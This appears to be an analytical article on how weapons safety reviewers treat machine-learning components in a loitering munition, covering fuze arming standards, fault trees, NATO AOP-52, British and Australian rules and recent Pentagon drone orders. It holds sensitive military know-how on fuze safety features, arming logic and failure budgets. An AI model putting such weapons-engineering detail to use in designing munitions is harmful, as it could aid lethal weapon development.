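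The limiting code also needs rigorous work. NASA classifies software as safety-critical if it controls or mitigates a hazard, and the Authorities give a safety requirement the same level of rigor as the function it belongs to. On the munition, the boundary check could therefore need a full code review. Engineers can complete that review, which they can't do for the classifier's weights.

### A learning mode that can be switched off

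For components that keep learning in service, Fornoff and the Department of Defense both recommend a *learning mode* that people can switch off. With the mode off, the system uses only the decision logic it had at launch. It may still develop new logic and store it for engineers to examine, but it can't act on that logic.

The department may allow a system to keep learning during a mission if the value of the new behaviour outweighs the risk of using logic that nobody has validated. Under one of its design precepts, which seems stricter, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. Fixed limits help reconcile the two. For example, a drone could learn better search routes inside its area while the boundary code stayed the same. The munition's classifier is frozen and doesn't need a learning mode, and a drone that destroys itself within the hour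 would have little time to benefit from one.

### Limits on an AI-flown fighter

The best-documented flights of this kind used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 on which the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI pilots. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), earlier versions of the AI had beaten human pilots in all five simulated fights but had not learned to follow safety rules, such as those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

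Live flights began in December 2022, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights, more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, and passes as close as 2,000 feet. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, mentions rules for breaking off an engagement in *Autonomy for the World*, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

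An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system with letting the team change the AI and fly it again within hours. The team didn't have to rebuild its whole safety argument after each change, which is the main practical advantage of such limits.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. Even if all 21 flights were comparable and independent, a record with no takeovers would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that pilots would need to take over in fewer than about 13 percent of flights. Most of the accounts come from the organisations that ran the program. The limits governed how the jet flew, and everyone knew the opponent was an F-16, so the flights provide little evidence about cases like the farmer's truck.

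## Keeping learned components out of fuze arming

A fuze keeps the warhead from exploding until the weapon has launched and is clear of its own side, then sets it off at the target. Fuze designers put a barrier inside the warhead long before anyone wrote code to constrain neural networks.

In an Army briefing, *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026) separate fuze safety from target detection at *safe separation*, the point at which an explosion would no longer seriously endanger the people who launched the weapon. They call the part before that point fuze safety and treat target detection as a question of reliability. The published rules for fuze safety are strict and include numerical limits. The rules for target detection are much looser, so a learned component is more likely to be used there.

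### Two safety features and a limit on failures

The US standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316, and its NATO counterpart is the standardization agreement STANAG 4187. The Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group, made up of Army, Navy and Air Force specialists, writes the US standard and helps run the NATO team. Revision F of MIL-STD-1316 dates from August 2017, and by August 2026 the group had started on revision G. NATO issued the current STANAG in June 2022.

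Janow (2012), who then chaired the Army's fuze board, wrote in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* that revision F included the requirements of the STANAG's fourth edition and added others. Janow said a later NATO edition was intended to replace the US standard, but the two standards are still separate.

*Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) reports that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. Fuzes of the Second World War introduced the requirement for two independent conditions before arming. Revision E of MIL-STD-1316, which the NASA Office of Logic Design dates to July 1998, keeps this rule. Integrated Publishing's *MIL-STD-1316E* requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintentional arming. Two different physical conditions, which fuze engineers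 call *environments*, must release these features, and at least one must occur after the weapon has begun to move. Designers should avoid using any condition that the fuze might meet before launch, such as the jolt of a dropped crate.

Fuze engineers distinguish an environment from an event. A soldier pressing a launch button is an event, and it doesn't show that the weapon has moved. Revision E makes an exception if the signal irreversibly commits the weapon to launch. Janow's summary of revision F ties arming to a sequence of actions that follow from sensing environments during and after launch.

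*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), an exercise for fuze designers, describes a proposal in which a weapon's guidance computer signals to the fuze that the computer has sensed the acceleration of launch. The quiz rules this out as an arming environment and gives several possible reasons. The one that fits best is that the fuze hasn't sensed the acceleration itself. The same objection would apply to a neural network, however well trained, that detected the launch and reported it to the fuze.

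The standard also limits how often the safety system may fail. Redington gives these limits for launched munitions, and revision E set the same ones:

| Phase | Fuze arms | Warhead goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

An armed fuze still needs a signal to fire, which may be why the limits on arming loosen as the weapon moves away. If the Army launched 100,000 loitering munitions whose fuzes only just met the standard, about 100 could arm after leaving the tube but before reaching safe separation.

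The arming delay has to last until the weapon reaches the safe separation distance. According to Soto, the Navy fuze panel's threshold for that distance is a chance below one in 10,000 that a hazardous fragment would hit someone if the warhead went off there. A program whose fuze needs to arm at a shorter distance has to seek formal acceptance of the risk.

### Why software earns little credit in a fault tree

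Nobody launches three million fuzes to prove the one-in-a-million limit. Engineers draw a fault tree and calculate the result from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a fuze can arm early only if two independent safety features both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

This just meets the limit before launch. Redington says the main purpose of the tree is to show that no single failure can defeat the design. He wants cautious engineering estimates as inputs, with no credit for a good production record. He thinks a tree relying on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point.

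The Army fuze board's guidance, as Redington reports it, puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100 percent. If a neural network replaced one of the two safety features, the calculation would become

1 × 0.001 = 0.001

which is a thousand times the limit. Hand-written code starts from the same assumption, so this convention doesn't single out machine learning. But Redington also allows engineers to lower a cautious starting figure if they can justify doing so. A short piece of written logic gives them something to justify it with, because a reviewer can check every path through it. For a network they would need test results, and three million launches without an error is not a practical test.

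### The terms for programmable logic

Fuzes may contain programmable electronics. According to Janow's summary, revision F requires any logic device that controls a safety feature to follow the joint publication JOTP-051, the Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012). The manual covers everything from simple logic circuits to microcontrollers, which are small processors. The 2012 edition has the same requirements as a March 2011 version, which Hughes (2011) set out for the fuze industry in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*. JOTP-051 is still in force, although it is being revised, and Ostar-Exel and Picinic list it as incorporated into STANAG 4187.

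The table sets the main requirements against a frozen network. The right-hand column is a judgment, since neither document discusses networks.

| Requirement | Could a frozen network meet it? |
|---|---|
| Use the least complex device that can practically do the job | Rarely, because a simpler device can usually detect a launch |
| Nobody can reprogram the device, and it does not keep its logic in memory that loses its contents without power | Yes, if the designers fix the weights permanently in the chip |
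| If every safety feature uses logic, at least two use dissimilar devices | Yes on paper, but networks with the same training data could share errors on different chips |
| Safety features are physically and functionally separate from each other | Yes |
| The finished device matches the documented design, with no later optimisation | Yes, if the developers compress the network before approval and not after |
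| Safety analyses cover all logic and functions in the device | No, except perhaps for very small networks |
| Documents show the complete logic flow, with inputs, outputs and timing | The arithmetic, yes; the reasons for a decision, no |
| Every production unit is identical | Yes |
| Developers document and control their tools | Yes, although the tools would include the training software and arguably the data |

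A frozen network passes more of these tests than one might expect. The ban on reprogramming rules out only a network that learns in service or receives updates. The rule on dissimilar devices was not written with training data in mind. Hughes explains dissimilarity in terms of the methods and materials used to make the devices, because the concern is that one fault in a chip design could defeat both features.

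Hughes also says that, where practical, at least one safety feature should use discrete components, which are separate electronic parts used in place of a programmable chip and contain no program. The manual's preference applies even to fuzes that rely heavily on electronics.

### Whether any rule excludes machine learning

No published fuze rule appears to forbid machine learning by name. The foreword to revision F, which Lalbahadur reproduces, lists a new paragraph on logic devices, 4.11, among the most significant changes since revision E, but nothing on machine learning. Ostar-Exel and Picinic name artificial intelligence and machine learning as technologies that affect fuze standards, along with hypersonic weapons and new logic devices, but give no rule for them. If networks are excluded from arming, it is because they cannot meet the general requirements.

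A determined program could dispute that. It could fix the weights in permanent memory and build every fuze alike. It could also print every weight, write out the arithmetic from the sensor reading to the arming decision, and claim that this was the complete logic flow.

Under the tenth requirement on Hughes's list, which decides the matter, all logic and functionality available in a device "shall be disclosed, documented, and assessed in safety analyses and evaluations". Hughes adds that undocumented functions in a safety feature are unacceptable. The program can disclose and document the weights, but assessing them means working out everything the network might do, including responses its developers never intended.

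Suppose a network reads ten successive measurements from a motion sensor, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible inputs is

256¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

A network that takes ten 8-bit measurements has 2^80 possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. A network with only two such measurements has 65,536 possible inputs, which a tester could run in under a tenth of a second. The result would be a complete table of answers, which the fuze could store instead of the network.

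The case is less clear when formal verification can prove a property of a small network without trying every input, for instance that it never arms the fuze when the measured acceleration stays below a set level. A panel might accept such a proof as an assessment. The program would still have to meet Hughes's first requirement, to use the least complex device that can practically do the job, and a device that compares the acceleration with the same level would be simpler.

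The rules would be hardest to apply to a launch so gentle that a simple threshold couldn't tell it from rough handling. A developer might then claim that only a trained network could practically recognise the launch, and the requirement for the least complex device would no longer exclude the network. But the developer would need examples of every kind of rough handling the weapon might undergo in years of storage and transport, and would still have to assess everything the network might do. A better response would be to choose a different physical condition that a simple sensor can recognise.

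Neither requirement is a legal ban. Soto explains that the Navy's fuze panel can judge a design compliant if it meets the intent of a requirement, as the panel interprets it. If the panel finds the design noncompliant, the program can determine the hazard, quantify the risk, consider ways to reduce it, and ask the appropriate official to accept the remaining risk. A program with a learned arming function would struggle to quantify the risk, since nobody could defend a figure close to one in a million. The official could still sign, but would be accepting an unknown risk to the launch crew when a conventional fuze was available.

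### How a classifier could become part of the fuze

A development team can unintentionally make arming depend on a learned component. The crew might reasonably want the loitering munition's warhead to stay unarmed during the search and arm only when the attack begins. An engineer could arrange this by having the classifier signal the fuze when it finds a military vehicle.

According to Janow's account of revision F, the control and operation of safety features must be functionally isolated from the weapon's other processes. If that is technically impossible, any component that helps enable the safety features, including software, counts as part of the fuzing system and has to meet the same standard. The program must also explain to the reviewers why it couldn't isolate the features. So a classifier whose signal released a safety feature would count as fuze software and have to meet requirements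 it almost certainly can't.

Logic that controls arming must also be *dedicated* to that purpose. The munition's classifier marks vehicles for the operator and might also be used to steer the camera, so it would fail this requirement even if reviewers could read every weight.

There is a reasonable argument for allowing the classifier's signal if it can only delay arming. If the fuze still needs both physical conditions and then waits for the classifier as well, a wrong signal could never arm it before the launch conditions had occurred, and the crew would be at least as safe as without the signal. The argument depends on showing that the extra connection can't interfere with the other features, and a panel might still treat the classifier as part of the fuze. The operator's command to attack, passed through hand-written code, would delay arming in the same way and be far easier to review.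 Because the command is an event and not an environment, it could be an extra condition but could not replace either of the physical ones.

Fornoff included a similar separation in his 2018 draft rules for unmanned systems, which require both non-deterministic software and safety-critical software to be physically and functionally partitioned. A frozen classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so a weapon program could claim that the classifier is deterministic. Janow's isolation requirement is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on how the other software behaves.

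### Detecting the target and timing the burst

Once the weapon has armed, the fuze determines when the warhead detonates. The simplest fuzes trigger on impact, while others sense a nearby target or use a timer to burst in the air. Neural networks could plausibly help decide whether the object ahead is a target, which part of it to aim at, and when to detonate.

These decisions carry different risks for the loitering munition. If the operator has chosen a truck and a network picks only the point to hit on it, an error of half a metre may make the attack less effective without endangering anyone else. The risk is greater if the network can drift to a neighbouring vehicle, because it is then choosing the target. A timing error moves the explosion. At 50 metres per second, a burst half a second early happens 25 metres back along the drone's path, where there may be people whom neither the operator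 nor the classifier assessed.

Fuze reviewers keep these decisions apart from arming by assuming the worst about the trigger. Redington gives a software-controlled trigger as a perfect example of a branch that engineers can cut from the fault tree. They assume that the software always sends the signal to fire, and then check whether the rest of the fuze blocks it. If the chance that the safety features fail before launch is one in a million, the chance of an explosion is

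1 × 0.000001 = 0.000001

A fuze can pass safety review without anyone analysing its trigger software, so it could still pass if a weapons program replaced that software with a neural network. For the period before arming, this is a strong argument for allowing learned target detection, because the safety case does not rely on the detector. The argument holds only if the network cannot affect the safety features.

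Redington says that fault trees do not cover whether the fuze functions as intended, and that the fuze boards examine safety before and during launch, up to safe separation. The Army also has a system safety review board, which looks at overall safety, including danger to people under a munition's flight path. Questions about a learned trigger fit that board better than the fuze panel.

### A learned command to fire after arming

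The calculation changes when the fuze arms. The safety features are supposed to stop blocking the signal at that point, so the chance that they let it through is close to 1. If reviewers go on assuming that the network always tells the warhead to fire, the result is

1 × 1 = 1

The assumption under which the network was harmless before arming is not useful after arming. Reviewers then need to know how often the network will be wrong, and the fuze standard sets no limit on its error rate.

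With a shell or a rocket, the gap may last only a few seconds, mostly over ground that the crew has chosen to attack. A loitering munition could search for half an hour. Suppose its fuze arms soon after launch, and a learned proximity trigger examines the scene ten times a second, with a one in 100,000 chance of a false signal each time. In 30 minutes it makes 18,000 decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false signal is

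1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

or about 16 percent. If the fuze arms only for a 20-second dive, the trigger makes 200 decisions while the warhead is live, and the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. Errors on successive pictures tend to come in clusters, so the chance over a long search may be well below 16 percent, but testers would have to measure it. Arming late removes most of the exposure however accurate the network is. Fornoff's draft likewise called for weapons to be energised as late as possible.

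In this example, the separation between arming and firing still protects the launch crew. The trigger can't set off the warhead beside the tube, so replacing it with a network doesn't make an early explosion there more likely. People beneath the drone during its search do lose protection, and they could include soldiers from the same side.

Revision E requires engineers to calculate the safety system's failure rate until safe separation, or for as long as friendly forces need protection from the weapon. For a drone that circles over its own troops, a board could argue that this need lasts until the attack begins, and so ask for late arming. But the board would have no figure to enforce, because the numerical limits that follow refer only to safe separation. The requirement also mentions only friendly forces, not civilians.

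Other rules have to cover the remaining hazards. Fornoff lists accidental firing and wrong target discrimination among the safety concerns for unmanned systems. Under his draft, a weapon should fire only if a human consents, or if whatever controls it consents and criteria that the operator set in advance are met. Autonomous functions may engage only targets that a person has defined beforehand. Under MIL-STD-882E, a network that could detonate an armed warhead with nothing able to intervene would have a criticality index of 1.

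On this reading, a learned trigger leaves the arming rules intact but needs a separate safety case that starts when the fuze arms. A program could easily omit that case, because the fuze panel may see a compliant safe-and-arm device and stop there, while the software reviewers may assume that the fuze panel covers anything called a fuze. The program's safety lead can prevent this by giving both panels the same diagram, which marks when the fuze arms and shows what can still stop the warhead from going off at each later moment.

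## Review under NATO and allied rules

An ally that buys or helps develop the loitering munition will review it under its own rules. NATO members share guidance on the software part of that review, but each nation decides for itself whether a weapon is safe enough.

### What AOP-52 is

NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems*, better known as AOP-52, is a manual for engineers and program managers. The alliance's ammunition safety group, AC/326, approved it. Edition B took effect in November 2016 and replaced an edition from March 2009.

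A separate agreement, STANAG 4452, records that the member nations will use the manual. NATO published the six-page 2016 version on the same day as Edition B. The agreement is meant to provide a "reasonable level of assurance" that munition software will behave with acceptable risk.

NATO calls AOP-52 a reference document, not a compliance document, and it doesn't override national standards such as MIL-STD-882E. But its design chapter often uses "shall", and an appropriate authority must accept any unacceptable risk that comes from ignoring the guidelines. In practice, a program can depart from AOP-52 if it records why and gets the risk accepted.

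The manual covers the safety process from the first plan to the final safety report, about a hundred generic design requirements, the reuse of existing software, and testing.

Edition B of NATO's guidance still seems to be current, as a standards retailer lists it as the latest. The ammunition safety group doesn't appear to have published anything on machine learning. Andrews reports in *What's going on in AC/326 and its sub-groups?* that its design and assessment subgroup spent most of an April 2019 meeting on updating existing standards, including a new series of guides for assessing different kinds of munition. The group may have done unpublished work on AI since then.

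### How the ratings differ from 882E

AOP-52 also combines the severity of a mishap with the software's control over the hazard to get an index from 1 to 5. For a mishap that could kill, the first four rows of the two matrices contain the same numbers. The main differences are in which row a function belongs to and how much work each index requires.

| Point of comparison | AOP-52, Edition B | MIL-STD-882E |
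|---|---|---|
| Control categories | I to IV, with II and III each split into commands (a) and information (b) | 1 to 5 |
| Who completes a Category III command | A person | A "control entity", which could be a device |
| Software that only advises | No category of its own | Category 4 |
| Software with no safety role | Category IV, with an index of 3 if the mishap could kill | Category 5, always with an index of 5 |
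| Autonomous software, Marginal or Negligible mishap | Index 2 or 3 | Index 3 or 4 |
| Category III software, Negligible mishap | Index 5 | Index 4 |
| Code work at index 2 | Walkthrough, review of safety-critical functions, analysis of the most important modules | None in the standard's own table |
| Code work at index 3 | Review of safety-critical functions | None in the standard's own table |
| Work left undone | An "appropriate authority" accepts the risk | The index sets the risk level, and so the rank of the person who accepts it |

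NATO's Category IV covers software with no part in a hazard. Such software has no mishap severity to look up, so it is unclear when the category's index of 3 would apply.

The munition's no-intervention and abort designs have an index of 1 under both documents. The interlock design has an index of 2 under both because an operator completes the command. If the program later replaced that operator with a second device, 882E might still allow Category 3, but NATO's wording would not.

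The advice-only design gets a worse rating under AOP-52 than under 882E, where the program can claim Category 4 and an index of 3. Under NATO's definitions, the classifier's boxes are information that someone uses to make safety decisions, so they fall in Category IIIb at best. The index is then 2, or 1 if a reviewer finds too few independent safeguards. The Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam reached the same result by reading 882E strictly.

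AOP-52 also weakens the plan to redesign weapons down to an index of 2. It calls for some code analysis at that index and some code review at 3, so all four designs would still need some examination of their code. But NATO tells each program to tailor the matrix early in development, and a program that plans to sell to allies should use that opportunity to propose substitutes for code analysis, such as data audits and searches for failures.

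### Which design requirements a neural network breaks

Most of the generic requirements concern the ordinary program around the network, which can meet them. For example, loops must have a documented maximum running time. A classifier does the same arithmetic for every picture, so its running time is easy to measure. But the trained weights fail several requirements:

- Every line of code must correspond to a design requirement and a test, and the software must contain no undocumented features. The weights fail both parts, as they fail the similar US tasks.
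- At least two people must be thoroughly familiar with the design, code, testing and operation of each module. Two engineers can know how they trained a network and how it scored, but neither can explain what its weights do.
- A module should be no longer than a printed page. At 500 numbers to a page, a network with a million weights would fill 2,000 pages. A program could reply that weights are data and not code, but the point of the rule is that people can read the module.
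- Programmers must make every change in the source language and then compile it. Weights have no source language. The closest equivalent is the training data together with the training program.

NATO also requires designs to prevent code from modifying itself. A network with fixed weights complies, but a model that keeps learning in service arguably breaks this rule every time it adjusts its weights.

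The requirement on input checks is the most important for a weapon. Software must check that inputs are reasonable before a safety-related function acts on them, and no such function may run on inputs "that cannot be verified". Code can verify that the classifier's label is one of two permitted words and that its score lies between zero and one, but not that the vehicle is military. Read literally, the requirement forbids the no-intervention design, in which the label alone starts the dive. The interlock design is easier to justify because a scout's report and an operator watching unmarked video provide some verification.

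Another requirement is to duplicate safety-related displays on separate devices where possible. For the original munition, a second screen showing the video without the classifier's marks would meet this requirement at little cost and give the operator a way to notice a wrong mark.

### Whether a pre-trained model is previously developed software

Teams that build a vision network usually start with one that a company or university has already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, then continue training it on their own pictures. NATO's rules for *previously developed software* cover commercial products, software that governments already own, older programs and libraries written for reuse. The rules don't mention trained models, but a pre-trained network fits the description well.

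If a program installs a supplier's model unchanged, it must apply the same level of rigor to the model as to any other software that handles the same hazard. Engineers must compare what the weapon needs with everything the model does, including things the weapon doesn't need, such as recognising dogs. The supplier must agree by contract to report any changes. Past use counts as evidence only if there are reliable records of failures in similar applications over similar periods, so a million downloads by hobbyists would not count.

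Tests must also show that commercial software can't be the sole control of a hazard. If the classifier in the no-intervention design is a commercial product, this requirement is a second reason to reject the design.

Under NATO's rule, any change made to fit existing software into a weapon counts as new software. If the program continues the training, every weight can change, and the whole model is then new. The program would need development evidence for a model whose first stage of training it did not observe. If the supplier does the extra training instead, NATO treats the supplier as a subcontractor, whose work must follow the weapon's full safety program. Either way, reviewers will ask about the original photographs, which the supplier may be unwilling or unable to provide.

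NATO suggests surrounding weak software with a *wrapper*, which is new code that controls what goes in and out. The wrapper can let a less trustworthy product work in a more demanding role, much as the boundary code does on the munition. NATO also suggests reverse engineering the software to produce a complete definition of what it does, but nobody can write that definition for a large neural network.

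In NATO's view, no amount of extra evidence will make software suitable if it fails more often than the hazard allows. For example, a classifier that mislabels 2 percent of civilian vehicles is unsuitable if nothing else can prevent an attack on one.

### How a safety case ranks the evidence

AOP-52 requires a *safety case*, the body of evidence behind a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. NATO ranks analysis showing that dangerous faults are absent highest, followed by statistics from realistic operation, then demonstrations and reviews, and finally evidence of good design and a good development process.

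Analysis of the first kind is not feasible for a large network, so test statistics are the best evidence available. Under the ranking, a measured error rate at least counts as evidence, whereas 882E's tables list tasks and do not include error rates. But the program must justify its statistical model and show that the test conditions represent the conditions of use. A program that had trained and tested its classifier only in the desert could not show this for snow. The safety report must also describe any counter-evidence, so a program whose classifier had failed in tests over snow would have to report the failure.

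### The British approach

The United Kingdom relies more on the safety argument. The Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03-OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2019) gives guidance on ordnance, munitions and explosives (OME). A project team builds the safety case, and an independent OME Safety Review Panel examines it. If the panel is satisfied, it issues an assurance statement.

The main standard is Def Stan 00-56, which covers safety management for all defence systems. AOP-52 is the primary guidance for munition software, and projects can also draw on industrial and aviation standards. The project uses its hazard analysis, not a preset integrity level, to determine how trustworthy each software function must be, then agrees on the work needed to show it.

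Projects must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. A project may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cost includes lost military capability as well as money. For example, if the ministry planned to buy 1,000 drones at £50,000 each, spending £400,000 to photograph vehicles through a winter would add 0.8 percent to the price. The project would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate. It might more easily argue that a check which rejected half of all valid targets reduced capability too much.

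The ministry tells projects to assume the worst when information is missing. For the munition, that would mean assuming the classifier is wrong over snow until someone has tested it there.

The ministry's example severity table also differs from the American one. A single death among the general public is Catastrophic, but a single death among the people operating the weapon is only Critical. In 882E, any death is Catastrophic. The British example measures frequency per person per year, which can make a large difference. Suppose each launch has a one in two million chance of killing a particular crew member, and the crew launches 400 drones a year. The yearly risk to that person is

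400 × 0.0000005 = 0.0002

or two in 10,000. On the British scale this is Probable and Critical, which together make the risk intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. An American engineer who counted per launch would rate the same hazard Improbable and Catastrophic, which is a Medium risk that the program manager can accept alone. The ministry stresses that its tables are only illustrations, and it requires partners in a joint project to agree on common criteria.

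The chapter covers only a munition's "inherent" safety and leaves other hazards to the rules for land, sea or air systems. A project could argue that the hazard of attacking the wrong vehicle falls under those other rules. As in the United States, the safety lead should settle early who will examine that hazard.

British rules are also changing. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA03 OME* web page, new codes of practice will eventually replace the 2019 guidance. The ministry's *The Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Safety Regulator (DOSR)* (2025) lists two of them, on managing safety risk and on the review panel. The certification code, the ministry's *DSA 03.OME Part 1* (2026), reached version 2.0 in February 2026. The regulations above these codes, its *DSA 02.OME Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Regulations* (2026), reached version 4.0 that July. A project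 should check these documents before relying on the 2019 chapter.

### Britain's separate rules for AI

The 2019 chapter doesn't mention machine learning. A munition with a learned component also comes under JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which the UK Ministry of Defence calls its principal framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. According to its entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, JSP 936 sets out principles such as human centricity and reliability, and gives guidance on governance, quality, safety, security and assurance.

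AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice*, a teaching card on military ethics, adds that staff who work with AI systems must be suitably qualified and experienced and must understand how those systems behave and where they fail. A crew trained only to fly the munition would probably not meet this standard, because they would also need to know which vehicles and conditions the testers had left out.

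The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, isn't public. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources* tells readers who need it to ask a contact in the ministry or its science laboratory. So a foreign manufacturer that wants to sell the munition to Britain can't check the whole framework on its own.

### Australia's conditions for foreign methods

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) publishes its rules for software in military aircraft. They don't cover munitions as such, and it isn't clear whether an expendable drone counts as an aircraft under them. They are still a useful guide to how an ally treats foreign methods.

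Under DASA's *Aviation Software*, engineers identify the worst credible result of a software failure. That result sets an assurance level, regardless of how likely the failure is. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet under DO-178C, a civil aviation standard.

The authority recognises American and British military approaches, including ones that use AOP-52, but they must be tailored and it must agree to them beforehand. It cautions that the US Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook and a British equivalent, Def Stan 00-55, are largely guidance and can produce incomplete evidence if people apply them without thought. It also says that British system safety requirements don't fully match Australia's. An American company could therefore complete every task in its own plan and still have more to do for an Australian customer.

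### When one country buys another's weapon

AOP-52 provides a shared vocabulary and format, which make it easier for the buyer's reviewers to use the seller's evidence. Neither AOP-52 nor the agreement behind it requires a nation to accept another's approval, and the US Air Force does not accept foreign certificates.

Review panels can reuse the results of physical tests more easily than other evidence. NATO (2026) describes an effort to harmonise two families of munition safety tests so that the panels that rely on them can share one body of evidence and spend less on testing. Results for a classifier's accuracy are harder to reuse elsewhere because accuracy depends on local roads, weather and vehicles.

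No public rule lists what a buyer must accept, so this table is a judgment about what a careful buyer would do with the munition.

| Seller's evidence | What the buyer would probably do |
|---|---|
| Fuze bench tests and fire tests | Accept them if the conditions cover the buyer's storage and transport |
| Review of the flight code | Accept it if the seller shares the code and the findings; otherwise test the software from outside |
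| Software index for each function | Work it out again under national rules |
| Classifier's error rate | Measure it again in the buyer's terrain, with local vehicles |
| Trials of operators catching wrong marks | Repeat them with the buyer's own crews |
| Tests of links to other systems | Repeat them with the buyer's own network |
| Signatures accepting risk | Obtain new ones |

For the buyer, the classifier is previously developed software. The seller may refuse to share the training pictures, perhaps because they would reveal how it collects intelligence. The buyer would then have to test the classifier as a black box, and NATO considers such tests weak evidence. The classifier may also misidentify local vehicles. If farmers in the buyer's country drive old army trucks, it may mark them as military even in perfect weather.

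Connecting systems in new ways can cause accidents even when no component has a design fault. NATO describes a coalition company that used a satellite navigation device, designed as a rescue beacon, to send an enemy convoy's position to an attack aircraft. The device briefly lost power and sent its own position when it restarted, and a guided weapon struck the company. NATO also warns that "target elevation" can mean height above sea level in one system and an angle in another. In the munition's interlock design, the hand-written check compares a vehicle's position with a scout's report. If the buyer's network used a different map reference system, that check could approve the wrong vehicle.

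A small test can show a buyer that the seller's error rate doesn't hold in the buyer's own conditions, but a buyer that wants to rely on that rate needs a larger test. Suppose the seller reports that the classifier mislabels 2 percent of civilian vehicles, and the buyer films 200 different civilian vehicles on its own roads in winter. At 2 percent, the buyer should see about four mistakes. If it sees 12, the seller's figure almost certainly doesn't hold in those conditions, because a result that bad would occur less than one time in a thousand at 2 percent. If it sees only four, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.5 percent.

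## Releasing cheap armed drones quickly

The Pentagon has ordered American review boards to respond within a month to requests to arm small drones, and it has removed some of the other approvals that such drones used to need. The boards may not have time for a full season of tests, as an ally would if it tested the loitering munition on its own winter roads.

### The July 2025 memorandum

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed the main order on 10 July 2025. The working terms are in an attachment to the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), and several of them affect safety review:

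- "Weapons boards" must respond within 30 days to a request to arm a small drone.
- The military departments must exempt small drones from airworthiness and materiel release requirements, "with few exceptions".
- Units account for small drones as consumable supplies and not as durable property.
- A colonel or Navy captain may buy small drones, test them and train with them. The same officer may test autonomous ones in controlled environments, but only if they are non-lethal.

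"Small" means Groups 1 and 2 of the military's drone classes. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025) gives weight limits of 20 pounds for Group 1 and 55 pounds for Group 2. A munition that a small crew launches from a tube would probably qualify.

*White House and DoD Unleash New Directives on Drones*, by Swanson, Coogan and colleagues, reports that the department marked the attachment as controlled information and did not publish it, but Fox News has posted a copy. The 30-day deadline is better sourced, because Ostar-Exel and Picinic quote it in their public briefing on fuze standards.

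The deadline is for a response, which could be a refusal or a request for more data. The order does not exempt small drones from the weapon boards or from MIL-STD-882E. The exemption from materiel release may matter more, because the Army gathers its evidence on a weapon's fuze and software during that process. If a drone skips it, the fuze board may still have approved the fuze, but there may be nobody responsible for checking that any evidence on the software exists. The services have kept some checks of their own. For example, Marines still fly small drones under an interim flight clearance from Naval Air Systems Command.

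Reviewers can read test evidence in 30 days, but a program can rarely produce it that quickly. A team that films 60 separate vehicles a day would record 1,800 in that time. Even if the classifier made no mistakes, the team could claim only that its error rate was below about one in 600 in those conditions. A program that wants a useful answer on day 30 therefore has to finish its tests before the 30 days begin.

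Hegseth also told the department to rate contracting officers and program executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness. Program executive officers accept Serious risks under the usual rules, so the order gives them a personal reason to accept those risks quickly.

### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

A later order covers weapons that bring down other people's drones. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, and the department released it on 2 October, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports. The department's own announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, gives the main terms:

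- Once a weapon has passed a safety review, no service may review the same configuration again for the same use, unless a "material change" has made it riskier in some new way.
- Approvers will give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports "low or manageable risk".
- Lawyers will generally finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Anyone who refuses a request must write down the reason and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
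- If an approver does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

The munition in the running example attacks vehicles, so these terms don't cover it. They would probably cover a similar drone built to ram other drones.

The rule against repeat reviews conflicts with the Air Force's practice of refusing other services' certificates. For counter-drone weapons, the memorandum seems to take precedence. Whether a service can still require its own review then depends largely on what counts as the same use case. The Navy could reasonably claim a new use case when a ship stores an Army interceptor in its magazine. It is less clear whether a base in Alaska could do so for a weapon the Army reviewed in Arizona, although a learned component might perform quite differently in the two places.

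Vincent reports that JIATF-401 will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved precautions. This should help the boards, which otherwise work out many of the same hazards separately. ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must use existing test results and clearances from other services and federal agencies when commanders face the same threat.

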